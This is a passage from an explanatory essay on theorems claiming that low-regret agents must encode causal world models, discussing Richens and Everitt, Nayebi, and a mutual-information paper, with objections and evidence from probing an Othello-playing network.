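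*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires a low failure rate only on average over a chosen set of goals, instead of on every goal. The proof treats each choice between incompatible outcomes as a bet. With a limit of three openings, turning left succeeds 65 per cent of the time and turning right 35 per cent. If the robot's success rate on this bet is within 5 per cent of the best, it can turn the wrong way at most 11 per cent of the time, because each wrong turn loses 0.30/0.65, or 46 per cent, of the best success rate. Bets with nearly equal odds reveal much less, since choosing wrongly barely lowers the success rate.

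Nayebi also states that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the probabilities recovered by these tests approximate P(next state | state, do(action)). These probabilities generally don't reveal causes within a time step or what would have happened after a different action. If chance plays no part in the outcomes, however, what would have happened can be determined.

Nayebi appears to disagree with Cifuentes about hidden states, holding that good performance doesn't generally reveal the true probabilities if different hidden mechanisms produce the same observations. Their conclusions differ because Nayebi's tests concern future observations, while Cifuentes's goals concern the real state. Nayebi's tests do require memory. If a light seen earlier indicates which of two doors will open, an agent that bets well on the doors must keep some trace of the light. The maze agent could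 forget its signal because its usual route never tested whether it remembered. As Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the two accounts of the virus and the inflammation are equally likely beforehand. A perfect doctor's decision after the virus disappears shows which account is right, so it carries one bit of information about the ward. The decision before the virus disappears is the same under both accounts, so it carries none. Nayebi groups this paper with studies that recover models in fully observed environments.

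### Recovering a model and having one

The theorems show that an investigator with the right method could work out a model from an agent's policy, but the agent may not have a model in the ordinary sense. Suppose the doctor in the ward follows a printed sheet that gives the best decision for every mixture of shifts. The doctor's regret is zero, and the investigator recovers the same causal graph as before, but the doctor may not know that the virus causes inflammation. The sheet gives the inflammation rates only indirectly, as a railway timetable gives the speeds of the trains to a reader who knows the distances.

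Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They do claim that no training method can produce a generally capable agent without supplying as much information about the environment as an accurate model contains. Likewise, whoever wrote the doctor's sheet must have known how the virus affects inflammation, or copied the decisions from a source that depended on it.

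This supports the paper's claim that developers can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, summarised as "No model-free path to general agents." Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy without building an explicit model. The theorem shows that if this method produces a general agent, an accurate model will be recoverable from that agent, not that the method must fail.

We can infer even less about what an agent already knows if it can gather new data after each shift. Richens and Everitt mention that their doctor might adapt by trial and error, giving the painkiller to some patients in the changed ward and comparing the results. This doctor would switch at the same points as the others, so the investigator would recover the same graph. Yet the doctor would have learned only whether the painkiller helps in each ward, and needn't have known anything about the virus beforehand.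 For such agents, the theorem implies that the original and new data together determine the causal model. It shows that an agent must already have the causal information only when the agent adapts without new data.

Another objection is that the theorem assumes almost everything it proves. An agent that makes the best decision under every intervention already has information about interventions, so it is not surprising that an investigator can extract causal knowledge from it. Richens and Everitt agree that the agent's best decisions are a kind of interventional information, but they find it surprising that so little of it is enough. The investigator sees only which decision the agent prefers and can still recover the relations among variables that the agent never observes. This is a good reply as mathematics, but the theorem is less useful for finding out whether a particular agent has causal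 knowledge, because checking that the agent has low regret under every shift could take an enormous number of experiments.

Richens and colleagues have a stronger answer to the objection that one can read a model into any behaviour. Some older theorems do allow this. Under the good regulator theorem of 1970, often summarised as "every good controller of a system must be a model of that system", even a policy that does the same thing in every state counts as a model. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice, one can assign beliefs and goals to a suitably consistent agent whether or not those beliefs are true. The new theorems recover the environment's real probabilities, so consistent choices alone don't qualify an agent as having a model.

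To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity and changed it. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions that could not have arisen in its training games. This is evidence that the network used the representation, and recovering a model from the network's choices could not have provided it. Inspection can also find knowledge that the recovery method misses, since an agent with an accurate model may still perform badly if it plans poorly.

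Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks being circular. They argue that researchers who require a network to respond correctly when they alter its internal model are already assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies to a definition that requires the correct response, but it applies less to the Othello experiment, where the researchers changed the board representation without knowing whether the predictions would change to match.
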